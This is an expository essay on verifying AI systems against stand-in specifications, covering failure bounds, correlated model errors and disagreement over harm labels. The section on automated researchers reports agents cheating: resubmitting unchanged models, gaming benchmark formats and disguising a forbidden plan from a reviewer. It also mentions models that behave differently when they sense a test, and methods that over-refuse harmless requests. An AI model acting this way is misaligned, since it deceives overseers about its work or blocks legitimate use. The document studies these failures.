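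That check would take far too long for any realistic network, so how much computing a proof requires also matters. Young has a related result about an AI system that checks whether it has interpreted its own instructions consistently. If each ambiguous term has two possible meanings and the instructions restrict which meanings can go together, finding a consistent combination is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. With 30 ambiguous terms, there are about a billion combinations. But this too is a worst-case result. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that proving simple properties of neural networks is also NP-complete, yet verifiers regularly do it for networks of moderate size.

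## What a proof against a stand-in proves

Suppose a verifier with enough computing power proves that a car's network brakes whenever a specification network recognises a stop sign. The car's passengers care how often the car will drive past a real stop sign. A short calculation can put an upper limit on that rate, but it requires knowing how often the specification network fails to recognise real stop signs, which the proof cannot establish.

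### The failure bound

Let c be the concept, here "this camera frame shows a stop sign". Let g be the specification network that stands in for c, and f the network that controls the car. The verifier has proved that f decelerates whenever g outputs "yes". A failure is a frame that shows a stop sign but for which f doesn't decelerate. As with the classifier attached to Audi's network, this can only happen at a sign that g missed, so

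$$P(\text{failure})\ \le\ P(c)\times P(g=\text{no}\mid c).$$

The last factor is g's miss rate. If 1% of frames show a stop sign and g misses the sign in 2% of those frames, f fails in at most 0.01 × 0.02 of all frames, or 2 in 10,000. The true figure may be lower, because f may brake at some of the signs that g misses.

The argument is partly circular because the bound is only useful if engineers know how often g disagrees with c, and they used g because nobody could define c. A verifier can't calculate that rate without a definition of c, so somebody has to measure it on signs that people have labelled.

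If g's miss rate were p, it would recognise m randomly chosen signs in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%, one needs

$$(1-0.001)^m\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\ \approx\ 2{,}995 .$$

So g has to recognise about 3,000 labelled signs without a miss, and one miss raises the number to about 4,700. After a perfect result, the bound is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 frame in 100,000. That figure is only as reliable as the test of g, however rigorous the proof is.

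The signs also have to be a fair sample. Three thousand frames of one sign, filmed as the car approaches it, tell engineers little more than one frame does. Since only 1% of frames show a sign, people have to look through about 300,000 frames to find 3,000. At two seconds per frame, that takes about 170 hours, which a carmaker can easily afford. An existing detector could find the frames faster, but it would leave out the signs it misses, and g may well miss the same ones.

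But the test gives only a modest guarantee. A car that encounters ten stop signs an hour could still run one every hundred hours. Testing against stricter targets soon becomes unaffordable. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how much labelled data it would take to show directly that a car's vision causes far fewer fatal accidents than German drivers do. Its most optimistic figure is 1.5 trillion frames, which would cost more than €1 trillion.

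### Where the bound stops helping

If the specification network g never outputs "yes", every f satisfies the requirement, which may have happened with Xie and colleagues' traffic signs. The bound does reveal the problem, because g then misses every sign and the bound becomes 1% of frames, which is all the frames that contain a sign. But someone who looks only at the verifier's output will see a valid proof. A network f that brakes at every frame also satisfies the requirement. To exclude it, engineers need a second requirement, that f keeps driving when there is nothing to stop for, and they then need a stand-in for "nothing to stop for" as well.

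The miss rate is also an average over the test conditions. If g misses 1% of clearly visible signs and 40% of snow-covered ones, and snow covers 2.5% of signs over the year, its average miss rate is about 2%. In a week when snow covers half the signs, its miss rate is 20.5%. The proof is still valid that week, but the bound rises from 2 frames in 10,000 to about 20.

An average miss rate means even less when somebody chooses the inputs. A vandal who wants cars to ignore a particular sign can look for a sticker that makes g output "no", and with that sticker on, the miss rate for that sign is 100%. Attackers could fool Redwood Research's injury classifier in under half an hour, even though its miss rate on ordinary snippets was very low.

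The bound is weakest when g comes from f itself, as when Kezins and colleagues define a region in a guardrail classifier's activations. If the classifier represents a harmful prompt as a harmless one, the prompt lands outside the region and the proof does not cover it. The region can also contain harmless prompts. For GPT-2, 44% of the test prompts inside the box-shaped region were harmless.

### Errors that systems share

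Xie and colleagues ask engineers to train f and g on different data so that the two don't make the same mistakes, because verification doesn't catch mistakes they share. Suppose f and g each miss 2% of signs. The verifier reports signs that f misses and g recognises, and engineers correct f until none are left. A successful proof therefore implies that f misses only signs that g also misses.

How many signs both miss depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Gottschalk and colleagues use the standard formula, where p is the miss rate of each network:

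$$P(\text{both miss})=\rho\,p(1-p)+p^2 .$$

| Correlation between errors | Signs that both networks miss | Failures per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 6 |
| 0.58 | 1.18% | 118 |
| 0.71 | 1.43% | 143 |
| 1 | 2% | 200 |

(The calculation assumes that correcting f doesn't change its behaviour on signs that both networks miss.)

The values 0.58 and 0.71 come from measurements by Gottschalk and colleagues, who trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When the two networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71, and training them on separate images reduced it to 0.58. Giving them different architectures or different starting weights made almost no difference. On a collection of small photographs, separate training images reduced the correlation from about 0.74 to about 0.66. The researchers could reduce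 it to zero by training networks to make different mistakes, but then each network made more mistakes. These networks were simple and often wrong, so the numbers may not apply to good sign detectors. Still, full independence would cut the failures fifty-fold, while the partial independence obtained with separate training data would cut them by less than half.

The same formula shows how much Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument for two sensing systems depends on the systems failing independently. With a correlation of just 0.01, the two systems would fail together about once in three million hours instead of once in a billion. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that demonstrating a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

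A stand-in for harm would probably be a language model, and language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For 349 models on harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models shared more errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since good models would all be marked wrong for giving the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

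Models also make similar errors on other tasks. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is expected, because any two forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, and the best single model got 90.5%.

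Shared errors matter most when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges and found that each overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Each judge also underestimated models better than itself. A language model used as g is therefore likely to overrate a chatbot f of similar origin.

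### Checking the checker

Instead of having people label signs for every new g, engineers can compare it with a larger and better network g′. A sign that g misses is either one that g′ also misses or one that g′ recognises and g doesn't, so

$$P(c\wedge \neg g)\ \le\ P(g'\wedge\neg g)+P(c\wedge\neg g').$$

Suppose the two networks run on ten million unlabelled frames, and in 5 frames out of 100,000 only g′ outputs "yes". If people have already established that g′ misses at most 0.1% of signs, or 1 frame in 100,000, then g misses a sign in at most 6 frames in 100,000. A computer can measure how often only g′ outputs "yes" without human labels, but the miss rate of g′ still depends on c. Engineers can check g′ against a third network, but this adds another measurable term, and the last term still depends on c.

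This regress can end with people, who can easily label stop signs. Bowkis and colleagues class similar tasks, such as judging whether an image contains a bus, as easy to supervise, and contrast them with tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. On those tasks the labels are also a stand-in, and a g that reproduces the labellers' mistakes will pass every test that uses their labels. A g trained before anyone knew asbestos was dangerous would have reproduced the mistake of labelling it safe.

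More evidence doesn't necessarily help, because it may all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but all depend on one doubtful assumption. Suppose each paper also has an independent 10% chance of being wrong for other reasons. If that were the only risk, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. But if the shared assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers are wrong if it is, the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to have more hidden dependencies of this kind than research by people, because the agents share weights and training data.

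### What the proof adds to the test

If g recognises all 2,995 signs in its test, the proof implies that f brakes at all 2,995. The engineers could have run f on the same images and claimed a miss rate below 0.1% for f without using g or a verifier. For one version of f under the test conditions, the proof therefore adds nothing to what they could learn by testing f on the labelled signs.

This approach becomes useful when f changes. If a carmaker keeps using the same signs to choose between versions of f, it will eventually pick one that does well on those signs by chance. Allowing for a choice among 1,000 versions takes about 9,900 signs instead of 2,995. If engineers train f on the signs it got wrong, the test is no longer fair. A proof avoids both problems because the failure bound doesn't depend on f. Engineers can test g once and retrain f as often as they like, provided they prove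 the requirement again each time. This suits Xie and colleagues' idea of reference networks supplied by regulators, who could keep the labelled signs secret and require a proof from every manufacturer.

A proof about f holds for all inputs, so it also covers situations in which f might behave differently from how it behaved in a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses systems whose behaviour depends on signs that they are being tested. For such systems, any finite set of tests is compatible with a whole class of systems that act alike during the tests and differently elsewhere. He trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the prompt had the same meaning without the signal. Tests of g still have this limitation, but g can be a plain image classifier, which has much less capacity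 than a chatbot to tell a test from ordinary use.

The best argument for the method is that it moves trust from a large system that changes often to a smaller one that does a single job. Roßbach and Leuschel's railway-sign check is a strong example, because its g is a short program that anyone can read.

Engineers can also lower g's threshold so that it errs towards "yes". This always improves the failure bound, which counts only misses, but f must then brake at g's false alarms too. If g misses 0.1% of signs but also outputs "yes" for 5% of the other frames, the car has to brake in about five frames without a sign for every frame with one. The miss rate at the lower threshold also needs testing. Catching 100 harmful prompts out of 100, like those of Kezins and colleagues, shows only that the miss rate is below about 3%.

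Another option is to require f to brake if any of several networks recognises a sign, so that it fails only if all of them miss it. Shared errors limit the gain, but the Colombian study suggests it may still be worthwhile. Although a majority vote did worse than the best model, at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions. On a legal exam, nobody knows which model is right, but with stop signs engineers can act on any "yes" as long as they accept the extra braking.

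### Automated researchers and their benchmarks

All of this assumes that f doesn't influence the inputs. A car's network doesn't affect which signs it meets, but a chatbot writes the answers that g judges. If developers train the chatbot until g accepts what it writes, any harmful answers that remain are ones g misses, and a miss rate measured on the chatbot's earlier answers no longer applies. How serious this problem is in practice is an empirical question.

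*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, provides the most extensive evidence so far. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, and jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets a harmful answer. They used public benchmarks as stand-ins for each. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to improve the scores by inventing training methods.

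Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. The score was a geometric mean across the three to five benchmarks for that failure, so it was zero if any one of them didn't improve. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

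The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. They also kept one more benchmark secret for each failure, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents new scenarios, found less misbehaviour in almost every comparison.

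The results were very different when agents had only one benchmark to optimise.

| What the agents optimised | Share of the gap closed there | Result on benchmarks they did not optimise |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per failure | 26% to 96% | Better than the untrained model for all ten failures |
| One prompt-injection benchmark | 71% | −12% and 2% of the gap closed |
| One jailbreak benchmark (three teams) | 69%, 24% and 79% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |

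(Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in a document or web page that the model reads. The jailbreak percentages are for the median agent's best method.)

A chatbot can also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything, which is like a car braking at every frame. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods rejected for too many refusals had closed far more of the gap than the accepted ones, 95% against 43% in one case. Some of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

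Even with several benchmarks, the last gains in score may not mean much. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking, on a scale where 10 is worst. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle methods had already achieved nearly all the improvement the audit could detect. The researchers leave open whether the last gains matter, since they audited four methods for each of the two failures.

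They also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. These limitations don't explain as easily why agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

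A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some attempts did more than one). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and no reported result depends on any of them. But Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating and the agents ran on the same model, so 2.4% is better read as a minimum, given what Kim and colleagues found about models that judge related models. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

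In a final experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. The agent was optimising for the audit score, so the score can't also serve as an independent check.

The study gives qualified support to relying on stand-ins. Optimising agents against several different benchmarks produced improvements that carried over to other benchmarks, while optimising against one produced almost none that did. The scores being optimised rose in both cases, so the researchers could not have distinguished the two from those scores alone. They had to test the agents on benchmarks that hadn't been used for optimisation. Those benchmarks are also stand-ins, and several of the benchmarks in the study use language models as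 judges. The method also requires a benchmark to exist, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare kinds of misbehaviour may have none.

### A result that would settle the dispute

An experiment with stop signs could test whether a proof against a stand-in adds anything to the labels used to build it. Road authorities know where they have put up signs, so the right answer doesn't depend on a network or a labeller. Two teams would receive the same labelled images. One would train and test f however it liked, and the other would use some of the images to build g and would have to prove f against it. The organisers would then count the signs that each team's car ran on unfamiliar roads, in bad weather and where signs had been vandalised. If the car with the proved network ran clearly fewer signs, the proof would have contributed something that the labels didn't. If both teams did equally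 well, critics would be right that the proof added nothing to the labels.

Harm has no register of correct answers, so people would have to judge the results of an equivalent experiment. Skilled attackers and automated agents would spend weeks optimising against a stand-in for harm, and judges who had no part in labelling its training data would then measure its miss rate. Sharma and colleagues' contest came closest to this, for one narrow subject, but it didn't estimate a miss rate. If the miss rate stayed low under that pressure, a proof against the stand-in would be evidence about harm itself. If the rate kept rising the longer the attackers worked, a proof would show only that the chatbot satisfies g.

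## How far people and models agree on what counts as harmful

A miss rate for harm is only as reliable as the judges who decide which answers are harmful. If two judges read the same 1,000 answers and disagree about 60 of them, researchers have to decide which judge was right before they can count the harmful answers that a stand-in missed.

### Agreement beyond chance

When harmful answers are rare, two judges can agree on most answers by chance. Suppose each judge marks 100 of 1,000 answers as harmful. Both mark the same 70, each marks 30 that the other doesn't, and both leave 870 unmarked, so they agree on 940 answers and disagree on 60. If each had picked 100 answers at random, they would still agree on about 82% of the answers, because both would mark about 0.1 × 0.1 of them as harmful and about 0.9 × 0.9 as harmless.

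Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.94-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.67 .$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 94% figure overstates how well these judges agree on what is harmful, because when one of them calls an answer harmful, the other agrees only 70% of the time.

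*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that two language models, judging whether chatbots had complied with unsafe requests, agreed on 95.2% of answers, with a kappa of 0.67.

### How much people disagree

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured how much people disagree about whether chatbot conversations are safe. They had 123 raters in the United States judge each of 350 conversations in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and endorsements, and a "yes" to any question counted as a rating of "unsafe". After the researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, 36,400 ratings remained, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

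Safety experts had also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. They chose "unsafe" where the crowd chose "safe" in 30% of conversations, and "safe" where the crowd chose "unsafe" in only 4%.

Most labelled sets have three to five raters per conversation, so the label depends partly on who happens to be chosen. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, the majority of a random panel of three will call it unsafe 35% of the time. With five raters the figure is still 32%, and with 104 it falls below 2%.

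In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A language model had written versions of each request at eleven levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. People disagreed most about the middle and upper-middle levels, which included a prompt asking which tools or objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

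Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% with interactions between traits. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and knowing a rater's age, politics and values tells a developer little about how that person will rate a particular prompt.

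Trained raters with a narrow task agree more. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals who knew mobile apps well used a written safety protocol to independently label 198 actions by AI agents that operate phones. The 95% confidence interval for their kappa was 0.69 to 0.85.

### Carelessness, unclear instructions and differing values

Two people can label the same item differently because one wasn't paying attention, because the instructions were unclear, or because they hold different views about harm. Each cause needs a different remedy, but kappa, a measure of agreement between labelers, doesn't distinguish between them on its own.

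Aroyo and colleagues looked for careless raters by recording how often each one took less than half, a third or a quarter of the typical time, and by checking whether any gave every conversation the same label.

To separate the other causes, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the rules that raters seemed to follow. The researchers listed things a conversation can contain, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the chatbot changes the subject", and a language model marked which ones occurred in each of the 350 conversations. For every rater, a program then found combinations of these features that predicted the rater's "unsafe" labels. The researchers did the same for the experts' labels and looked for rules that only the rater had, which showed where the rater's judgment differed from the experts'. As a check,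 they instructed one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered both instructions from the labels alone.

| Cause | How researchers detected it | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Very fast work, identical answers | 19 of 123 raters | Drop the ratings |
| Misread task | A rule that responds to the user's words, though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply | "Unsafe" for a harmful question that the chatbot handled safely | Explain the task better |
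| Unclear policy | A rule about a case that the policy doesn't settle | The chatbot changes the subject instead of refusing | Rewrite the policy |
| Differing values | A rule that predicts one demographic group's majority but not another's | A user says the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replies kindly and moves on | Decide whose view counts |

In the flat Earth case, Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters tended to accept it. The researchers also checked whether the rules explained disagreements attributed to differing values. They took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and counted how many matched only the first group's rules. They don't claim that belonging to a group causes anyone's verdict.

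The separation is less clean than it looks in the table. Oesterling and colleagues used all 123 people's ratings, so some of the apparent misreadings may come from the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped. The flat Earth case could just as well count as an unclear policy, since nothing told raters whether a chatbot must correct a false belief. Oesterling and colleagues accept that this boundary is blurry, because a developer often can't remove a disagreement by clarifying the policy without choosing between values.

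### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge whether an answer is harmful, because human review is slow. On clear cases the models agree with people fairly well. *Single Canonical Prompts* reports a kappa of 0.86 between its main judge and only one human, who labelled 185 answers from a sample with extra unsafe ones. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, kappa between the model judge and human reviewers was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

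Judges can agree on averages and still disagree on individual cases. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) had two models judge the same 15,822 answers. The two models ranked the tested chatbots almost identically, but their kappa on individual answers was 0.79 for "safe" against "unsafe" and 0.63 with four labels. Disagreement like this can leave a ranking of chatbots intact, but it undermines a definition, which consists of the individual verdicts. Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of five models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of the items in a set about drugs and weapons.

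Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, also tested whether each of six models gave consistent judgments when the language or wording changed. They translated questions and answers into five other languages, and reworded some answers in ten ways meant to keep the meaning. The models' judgments were more consistent on violence and crime than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

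For the second group, a judge called Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.09. This can happen when a judge almost never says "unsafe". If it flags 7 of 1,000 answers in English and 7 in French, and only one answer is on both lists, its verdicts match on 98.8% of answers but its kappa is 0.14. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that such scores can also be unfairly low when one label is this rare, because a handful of answers determines them, and recommend reading them together with the percentage of matching verdicts.

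Another judge in that study, GPT-4o-mini, never changed its safety verdict on the advice, so there was no variation from which to calculate an alpha. It had also written the advice, and Kim and colleagues' results on related models suggest that it would judge its own work leniently. Claude Haiku 4.5, also a judge in the study, called most of the same advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in a regulated field. This looks more like a different policy than an error.

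The wording of the judge's instructions also affects how many answers are labelled harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared twelve versions of the instructions given to a single judge. The share of answers that the judge called harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points, and by up to 20.1 points between versions that differed only in surface wording. The rate of harmful answers that a company reports therefore depends partly on how it worded its judge's instructions.

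Judge models do worst on material unlike what their developers tested them on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers to adversarial requests and on answers from unfamiliar models. Half the cases were harmful according to human labels, and the judges' performance was often close to random guessing. A proxy for harm would have to handle the same kind of material.

Models are better at classifying harm than at detecting it. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify reported AI incidents by type of harm, victim and company responsible. On 100 incidents, the model's agreement with a human had a kappa of 0.92. But somebody had already judged each event harmful enough to report, so the result doesn't show how well the model detects harm.

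### Lists of harms that don't match

Raters usually work from a list of categories, and the lists differ. The hazard benchmark AILuminate has twelve categories. *AgentDoG* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has ten kinds of real-world harm, and separately classifies where a risk came from and how the agent failed. A widely cited taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, which Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) describe and use in *ECHO*, has five broad types. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, say that no agreed list exists and propose one with 66 entries, which covers harm to animals, plants, institutions and the dead.

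Three invented cases show how far apart the lists are:

| Case | *AgentDoG* | Shelby and colleagues | Khan and Prithula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruitment program rejects applicants from one ethnic group | Fairness, equity and allocative harm | Allocative harm | Algorithmic discrimination, a financial or occupational harm |
| A badly controlled factory kills the fish in a river | Physical and health harm | Social system harm | Harm to animals and ecosystems |
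| A booking agent makes a mistake and a traveller misses a flight | Functional and opportunity harm | Only if the agent works worse for people like the traveller | Perhaps "AI and automation harm" |

All three lists include the first two cases, under different names. The missed flight is a more serious problem than the difference in names, because it's a harm on one list and, for most travellers, an ordinary mistake on another. Two teams of raters using different lists could each agree perfectly among themselves and still produce labelled sets that define different concepts.

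Khan and Prithula tested their list by fitting more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents into it, along with the disasters in 16 works of science fiction, which is some evidence that the list is broad. But Allmendinger and colleagues point out that incident databases define "incident" in different ways, and a harm that no editor thought worth recording can't reveal a gap in the list.

### How the meaning of "safety" has widened

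The lists have also grown. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes its title term from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts related to harm tend to expand. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. It came to include adults, online messages and acts that were neither repeated nor intended.

Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has broadened in the same way in AI. In safety engineering, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health meant injury, death and severe psychological damage. In writing about AI, the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, and milder ones, such as low mood or dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli compare engineering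 definitions with government papers, research and law, but they don't count how people use the word. Part of the change may also come from a different group of people starting to use it.

They don't say whether the widening is good. It makes engineers look for harms they used to ignore and requires anyone who claims a system is safe to specify what it is safe from, but it also overloads the field. One critic they quote compares it to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and redundancies as well.

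Labels become outdated as the meaning of "harmful" changes. An old label that called asbestos harmless was mistaken, but a rater who ignored low mood in 2010 may have applied the word correctly as engineers then used it. A labelled set used as a definition therefore needs a date, and somebody has to decide when to relabel it.

### Whose verdict becomes the label

The usual way to turn many verdicts into one label is a majority vote. It gives a verifier the yes-or-no answer it needs, cancels out random mistakes, and comes close to what most people mean by "harmful". But it treats a considered minority view the same as a verdict from someone who misread the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules that pick out conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn these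 rules. The researchers suggest adding each group's rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group objects, but with enough groups this could leave a chatbot able to say very little.

Aroyo and colleagues prefer to keep the whole distribution of verdicts, so that a conversation that divides people 51 to 49 doesn't look the same as one that divides them 99 to 1. A specification could use the distribution directly. If q(y) is the share of people who would call an answer y harmful, the requirement for a chatbot f is

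$$\forall p:\quad q(f(p))\le t .$$

The threshold t is then a public number that anyone can dispute, but it can't be too low. If 15% of raters vote at random, even a perfectly harmless answer gets about 7.5% "harmful" votes, so a threshold of 5% would forbid everything. The method also needs dozens of raters per item and a trained model to estimate q for new answers.

The remaining option is to specify whose judgment counts. A pharmacist's opinion on whether a dose is lethal is worth more than the majority opinion of strangers. Specifying the judge also makes somebody accountable for the label, and it avoids the limit behind Young's entropy measure, since a rule then has only one judgment to match. However, Tantalaki and colleagues cite research showing that experts can overlook everyday consequences that ordinary people notice, and Fearnley and Habli think the boundary of "safety" is a political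 matter because it affects who gets funding and what regulators do.

Storing the full distribution of judgments seems best, since anyone can work out the majority from it later, but not the reverse. Developers still have to choose whose judgments to collect, because both the distribution and the majority depend on who the judges are. If they don't specify a group, the judgments come from whoever happened to apply for the job.

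### How much agreement a definition needs

How high kappa must be depends on what the labelled set is for. In the stop sign example, engineers wanted to show a miss rate below 0.1%. A stand-in for harm that perfectly reproduced the verdicts of the first judge from the start of this section would miss 30% of the answers the second judge called harmful. If 10% of answers are harmful, two judges would need a kappa of about 0.999 to differ on fewer than one harmful answer in 1,000. The figures above for people and models range from 0.56 to 0.86 on harmfulness.

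A panel of raters can be more reliable than its individual members. If each rater carelessly misses 10% of harmful answers, independently of the others, the majority vote of a nine-person panel misses fewer than 0.1%. Panels don't help when raters disagree about values. If half the population considers an answer harmful, the majority of a randomly chosen panel is equally likely to vote either way, whether the panel has nine members or 901.

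A set of labelled messages could reasonably serve as a definition if a fresh panel from the same named population almost always returned the same majority labels, even after the messages were reworded or translated. A request for help buying the ingredients of a nerve agent would probably pass this test, but the question about tools in the academic literature on self-harm would not. Messages that failed would get a third label, "contested", and a proof would not cover them. The drawback is that attackers would aim for the contested region, as Redwood Research's paid attackers mostly did when they produced borderline injuries.

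## What hand-written definitions in symbolic AI showed

Disagreement about harm can't be the only reason it lacks a formal definition. From the late 1950s, researchers in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements, tried to write down in logic what everyone knows about cups, eggs and water. They struggled even though people already agree on how to apply these concepts.

### Water, eggs and everyday physics

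John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1959 that a program should store its knowledge as sentences in logic and act on what it can deduce from them. Everyday statements have exceptions, however. Most birds fly, but penguins don't. McCarthy later dealt with this by letting a rule hold by default:

$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{Bird}(x)\wedge\neg\mathrm{Abnormal}(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Flies}(x).$$

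The program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. Given the rule that birds fly unless they are abnormal, it concludes that a bird called Tweety flies, and withdraws that conclusion if it is told that Tweety is a penguin. The program can therefore use a rule before anyone has listed all its exceptions, but somebody still has to specify what makes a bird abnormal.

In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed formalising all of everyday physics. He wanted researchers to write the theory first and the programs later, because the shortcuts that get a program running would distort the theory. Each member of a committee would take one group of related concepts, such as support or measuring scales, and Hayes worked out the one for liquids. Researchers admired the plan, but the committee never met. It was also hard to decide what belonged in the theory. Hayes had chosen physics partly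 because people seemed to agree about it more than about most subjects, but he recalled a two-hour debate about whether a picture hanging on a wall is "in" the room.

Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, judged that researchers were close to knowing how to represent everyday knowledge only about time. Much remained unknown about how to represent knowledge of space, physics and people's ordinary understanding of one another's minds, and little was known about how to represent biology or social institutions. A definition of harm would need most of this knowledge, because people can be harmed in their bodies, feelings or property.

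Davis had set a much smaller challenge in 1997. *Common Sense Problem Page*, by Miller and Morgenstern, gives his description of a cook who cracks a raw egg on the edge of a glass bowl and pulls the shell apart so that the contents fall in with the yolk unbroken. The task is to write a theory from which this follows. The difficulty lies in working out what happens in variants, such as when the bowl is upside down or made of loose-leaf paper, or when the cook uses a hard-boiled egg or a coconut. A good solution has to handle a wide range of these and contain parts that can be reused in other problems.

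Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan each published a solution in logic between 1998 and 2004. Morgenstern's is 52 journal pages long, according to PhilArchive. In *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, Shanahan also asks how a robot's interaction with the world could give the symbols their meaning.

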